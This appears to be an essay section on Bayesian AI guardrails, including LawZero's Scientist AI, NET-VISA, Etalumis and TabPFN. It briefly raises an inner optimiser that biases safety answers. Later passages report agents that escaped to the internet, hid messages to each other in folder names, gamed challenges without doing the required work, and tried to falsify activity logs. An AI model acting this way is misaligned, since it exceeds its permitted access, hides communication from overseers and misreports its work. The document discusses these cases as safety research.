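Suppose a guardrail must decide whether a drug would damage a patient's liver. The Explainer generates the hypothesis that the patient has undiagnosed hepatitis. The network assigns this a probability of 2 per cent, and assigns liver damage a probability of 30 per cent with hepatitis and 0.1 per cent without it. The total risk of damage is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.7 per cent, which is below the limit. A doctor who reads the trace might know of an outbreak and put the chance of hepatitis at 5 per cent. The risk is then about 1.6 per cent, which is above the limit, so the guardrail should refuse.

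This is better than an explanation written after the fact, because the figures in the trace determine the answer. Training also penalises contradictions between them, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss. But the trace doesn't show where the 2 per cent came from, and it omits any facts the Explainer didn't generate. If the patient takes a second drug that makes the first one toxic, a trace without that fact would look just as complete.

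A network might also hold information that it doesn't report. Getting a model to report this information, rather than what people would say or like to hear, is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021. Part of LawZero's answer is to separate facts from claims in the training data. If a company's website says that its drug is safe, the data record only that the website said so. Whether the drug is safe becomes a separate, unseen variable, which the network must estimate to explain what the company and everyone else have said. A user can then ask about the drug itself rather than the website. This depends on the network learning what such questions mean in fields where it has seen many claims and few verified facts.

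Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem "is not fully resolved". Some of what a network represents may have no equivalent in words, so it could never appear in a trace. They worry about an inner optimiser that gives coherent explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such an optimiser would either reveal itself in the explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the size of C and R.

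## How far has each approach been scaled?

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI, which would let researchers begin to test whether C and R are small. The model-based systems that already work each handle one kind of problem. NET-VISA locates earthquakes and explosions, Etalumis reconstructs particle collisions, and TabPFN predicts missing entries in tables. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, handle far more kinds of problems, and their developers built them without computing posteriors explicitly.

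### NET-VISA

The treaty that bans nuclear tests relies partly on a worldwide network of seismic stations. Software at a data centre in Vienna turns each station's recordings of ground vibrations into a list of arrivals, each with a time, a direction and a few other measurements. The system must then group the arrivals that came from the same event. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) explains why this is difficult. About 120 stations record many thousands of arrivals a day, and up to 90 per cent of them are noise. The automated system in use at the time missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of the events it reported weren't real, so a large team of analysts had to correct its output.

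In his lecture slides *The Future of AI*, Russell writes the NET-VISA model as a probabilistic program of 14 statements. One gives each event a 0.999 probability of being an earthquake. Another places earthquakes mostly where earlier ones occurred, but lets explosions happen anywhere. A third makes events ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Others give the probability that a station detects a particular type of wave, and when that wave should arrive.

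Seismologists can improve one of these statements without rewriting the others. The 2013 version assumed that events were equally likely at every depth down to 700 kilometres. In tests it found 17 of the 31 events below 400 kilometres, while the older system found 20. That is too few events to prove anything, but the assumption was an obvious possible cause of the lower count, and a later version uses a prior that depends on depth.

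NET-VISA doesn't compute the full posterior. It searches for the single most probable explanation of the arrivals, using four kinds of step:

1. Propose new events. The angle at which a wave arrives indicates how far it has travelled, so one arrival's angle and direction are enough to suggest a location.
2. Assign each arrival to the event and wave type that explain it best, or to noise.
3. Try 100 random adjustments to each event's place, depth, time and magnitude, and keep the best.
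4. Delete any event with a score below 1.

The score compares two explanations, one that includes the event and one that treats its arrivals as noise. Suppose the prior contributes a factor of 0.000001. At each of three stations, the event explains the arrivals 500 times better than noise does. Two more stations recorded nothing, although each had an even chance of detecting the event. The score is 0.000001 × 500³ × 0.5², or about 31, so the event stays.

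If one of those arrivals belongs to another event, its station counts as silent too. If that station had a 50% chance of detecting the event, the score falls to 0.000001 × 500² × 0.5³, or about 0.03, and the search deletes the event. Older methods typically ignored the silent stations.

Arora and colleagues tested the system on a week of data not used to fit the model. They counted how many of the events on the analysts' final list each system found.

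| Magnitude | Events | Earlier system | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| All, including unknown magnitudes | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the earlier system without reporting more false ones. It processed a week of data in 4.5 days on a single processor core, fast enough to keep up with the data from the stations. Its search was also faster and more accurate than the simple MCMC methods the researchers tried.

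But a search for the best explanation can leave out other plausible ones. For one poorly recorded event north of New Zealand, the posterior had more than one peak, and NET-VISA returned one more than 200 kilometres from where the analysts had placed the event. NET-VISA also doesn't give an auditor the probability that an explosion took place, so it doesn't solve the harder problem of estimating risk.

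The NET-VISA project began in 2009, but analysts have used its output only since 2018, to supplement the older system's. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) tested a newer version in a configuration that copied the operational environment, with a human analyst reviewing the results. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of CTBTO, the organisation that runs the monitoring network, its technical working group approved NET-VISA in 2025 as the new starting point for analysts. The report gives no date for the switch, and people will still review the events. Russell's earlier slides therefore seem premature in calling NET-VISA "the operational system".

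Russell's group has also tried a more ambitious model, described in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), that infers events from the raw vibrations instead of a list of arrivals. Seismologists had developed separate techniques for triangulating an event and for matching its signal to earlier ones, and both follow from inference in this model.

### Etalumis

Many sciences already have detailed simulators, but rewriting a million lines of code as a probabilistic program would take too much work. In 2019, Atılım Güneş Baydin and colleagues introduced Etalumis, which lets an existing simulator work as a probabilistic program with only small changes. Whenever the simulator's code calls for a random number, Etalumis intercepts the call and can supply the value itself.

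They tested it on Sherpa, a simulator that physicists use for collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The task was to use a three-dimensional pattern of energy in a detector to infer the momentum of a tau lepton and how it had decayed. This short-lived particle can decay in dozens of ways. A neural network proposed values for the simulator's random choices, using inference compilation, described earlier.

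Training ran on 1,024 computers with 32 processor cores each, at 450 trillion operations a second. The baseline, an MCMC run, took about 115 hours for one observation. The trained network gave a comparable posterior in about half an hour, 230 times faster, not counting the time spent on training.

Etalumis shows that amortized inference can work on a program far larger than the examples in most research papers. But particle physicists spent many years developing that program, and they have an unusually precise theory of their subject.

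### TabPFN

TabPFN uses one trained network to make predictions from tables about any subject. For example, a hospital with a table of patients and their diagnoses could use it to predict the diagnoses of new patients. Most methods train a new model for each table, but Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues, who introduced TabPFN in 2022, trained a network once on simulated tables. To make each table, a program draws a random set of causal relationships and generates data from them. It then hides some entries, and the network learns to predict them from the rest.

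With enough training, a network trained on simulated tables should give the average prediction of all the rules that might have produced the table, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For example, suppose each table records the flips of a simulated coin whose bias (its probability of heads) is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the first three flips are heads, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 on the next flip. A network trained on many such coins will learn to predict 0.8, although it never has to output the coin's bias.

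| Version | Intended limits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, 2022 | 1,000 rows, 100 columns | About as accurate as automated model-selection systems, and up to 230 times faster |
| TabPFN v2, January 2025 | 10,000 rows, 500 columns | In 2.8 seconds, beat a combination of other methods tuned for four hours |
| TabPFN-2.5, November 2025 | 50,000 rows, 2,000 columns | Beat the default version of XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, on every small or medium classification table tested |

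These results come from collections of standard test tables. TabICLv2, a competing model that another group trained on simulated tables and released in early 2026, can handle about a million rows. Larger tables are difficult because the network compares rows with one another, so five times as many rows requires about 25 times as many comparisons.

Training TabPFN v2 on about 130 million simulated tables took only two weeks on eight graphics processors, which suggests that amortized inference can be useful well beyond a single scientific problem.

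TabPFN gets this breadth from a very general prior. Its simulator contains no medical knowledge, and the network would treat a column of blood pressures much like a column of house prices. It also returns predictions without the theory behind them, so a doctor can't find and correct the assumption that led to a wrong diagnosis. TabPFN is therefore good evidence that Bayesian prediction can scale, but much weaker evidence that well-founded AI can.

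### What LawZero has built

Scientist AI is supposed to combine TabPFN's speed with explicit theories about any subject. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried Scientist AI's inference methods only on theories about particular domains. Those theories were short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. They wrote that whether the methods could scale further "remains to be shown".

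In one such study, from 2022, Tristan Deleu and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to generate diagrams of which variables cause which. One of their data sets covered 11 molecules involved in signalling inside cells. Eleven variables allow about 3 × 10^22 possible diagrams, too many to list, but writing one down takes only 110 yes-or-no answers, one for each possible arrow. A theory of how a hospital treats its patients would be much longer, and someone would first have to decide what its variables were.

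LawZero's July 2026 paper develops the safety argument but reports no experiments. The design needs a way to turn ordinary documents into records of who said what. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for this step but give no completed algorithm, and they leave an efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. Two months later, Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, still described Scientist AI in terms of "design requirements". In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

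The case for Scientist AI currently rests on theory and small experiments. None of these papers reports a measured inference error for a Scientist AI of any size, so we can't extrapolate the error to a larger one.

### How frontier models avoid the hard sum

Language models became broad partly because their basic training avoids the sum over unseen causes that makes Bayesian inference hard. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. To compute each word's probability, the network scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary and divides that word's score by the total. For a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, the total is a sum of 100,000 terms, which a graphics processor can compute almost instantly.

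The hard sum returns when a language model has to account for later text as well as earlier text. Suppose we fix the start and end of a paragraph and want the ten missing words in the middle. There are 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible middles to sum over. A language model can write a plausible one, but nothing guarantees that it chooses among them with the probabilities implied by its own word-by-word predictions. The developers of frontier models found a training task that avoids intractable inference rather than making it tractable, and the resulting models turned out to be useful for a huge range of other tasks.

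A guardrail for these models would have to cover a wide range of behavior. Lu and Bengio describe a cybersecurity test in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service for installing software and reached the public internet. The agents also used the service to leave messages for one another, at one stage by writing them into folder names. A guardrail built like NET-VISA would need a variable for this possibility, and its designers would probably not have thought of one.

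Bengio and colleagues argue in the July paper that Scientist AI need not be narrower than a language model. For any unfinished text, each possible next word corresponds to a statement, such as "the next word is 'rain'". The probabilities of these statements together make up a language model's prediction. A network that estimated them well would therefore keep what a language model learns from text, and Bengio and colleagues say it could do so with the same architecture, data and computing power. They claim only that this is possible in principle, treating it as an engineering requirement without verifying that current training methods can meet it.

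### Expensive inference or too little investment?

The gap may exist because the model-based approach needs so much computation for inference. Suppose a model of text includes unseen causes, such as what each writer believes, and training has to consider 1,000 possible sets of causes for every document. If each set takes as much computation as an ordinary prediction, the developer can train on only a thousandth as many documents as a rival who trains a language model with the same amount of computation. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that model-based systems lead in games, where the rules are known, but have generally done worse where the system must learn its world model. They thought a lack of efficient inference might be one of the reasons.

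Bayesian methods may have stayed small because few people have tried hard enough to scale them, rather than because inference is too hard. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored the newer neural methods of inference at frontier scale. The number of table rows TabPFN can handle rose fiftyfold in three years on modest resources, which supports this view. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant, and that is very little by the standards of frontier AI.

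These explanations are hard to separate because developers invest in methods that improve reliably with more computing power, as next-word prediction did early on. I expect that the amount of computation inference requires explains more of the gap before neural inference became practical, and that underinvestment explains more of it since.

But neither explanation accounts for the shortage of models. Scientists had spent decades working out the theory behind NET-VISA, Etalumis and the gravitational-wave systems. Doctors had compiled much of the knowledge in QMR-DT. Nobody has a comparable model of business, politics or computer networks, and faster inference would not by itself provide one. Probabilistic circuits can learn from text without such a model, but their hidden states have no stated meaning.

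A useful experiment would train two networks on the same text with the same computing power, one to predict the next word and the other to approximate a posterior over explicit theories. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the second falls further behind or catches up. The experiment would also need questions with known exact answers, because good predictions alone don't show that the inference is accurate.

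### Could AI build better inference engines?

AI systems that write code and proofs could reduce the specialist work that each model needs. NET-VISA's first search step depends on someone noticing that a single arrival can suggest a location. An AI could look for similar shortcuts in every new model and write proposals that use them. It could also rewrite a model in an equivalent form with lower treewidth, then prove that the two versions give the same probabilities. Another program could check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote it.

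Proofs would be safer than tests here. In the incident that Lu and Bengio describe, the agents found a way to calculate the answers to their cybersecurity challenges without carrying out the required attacks. About 7 per cent of the agents examined had also tried out a way to make the activity record show a different command from the one they had run. An AI asked to make an inference engine pass a calibration test might likewise tune the engine to the test. A checked proof leaves less room for this, although people still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

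AI might also find the guaranteed bounds that current tools can compute only for short programs. To show that the posterior probability of injury is below one per cent, it needs a lower bound on P(evidence) and an upper bound on the total prior times likelihood of all harmful explanations. One harmless explanation whose prior times likelihood is 0.002 proves that P(evidence) is at least 0.002, so the harmful total must be below 0.00002. Examples can't establish that upper bound, because it must cover every harmful explanation, including those that nobody has thought of.

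A clever argument can make it much easier to prove that a formula can't be satisfied. Suppose a formula states that each of 101 logins belongs to one of 100 people, and that no two logins share an owner. This is impossible because there are more logins than people. But many programs for satisfiability rely on a simpler kind of reasoning called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps for formulas of this type. An AI that found the counting argument could replace an infeasible search with a short proof.

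The hardness theorems still apply to an AI that designs a new method for each model, because the AI and its method together form one inference algorithm. The time the AI spends looking for a shortcut counts towards that algorithm's running time.

For some questions there may be no short proof. In the construction with φ, proving that A is impossible means proving that φ has no solution. Most complexity theorists believe that no proof system with quickly checkable proofs has a polynomial-length proof for every formula that has no solution. This conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If it is correct, even an AI with unlimited computing time could not give the guardrail a short proof for every safe action, so a guardrail that required one would have to reject some safe actions.
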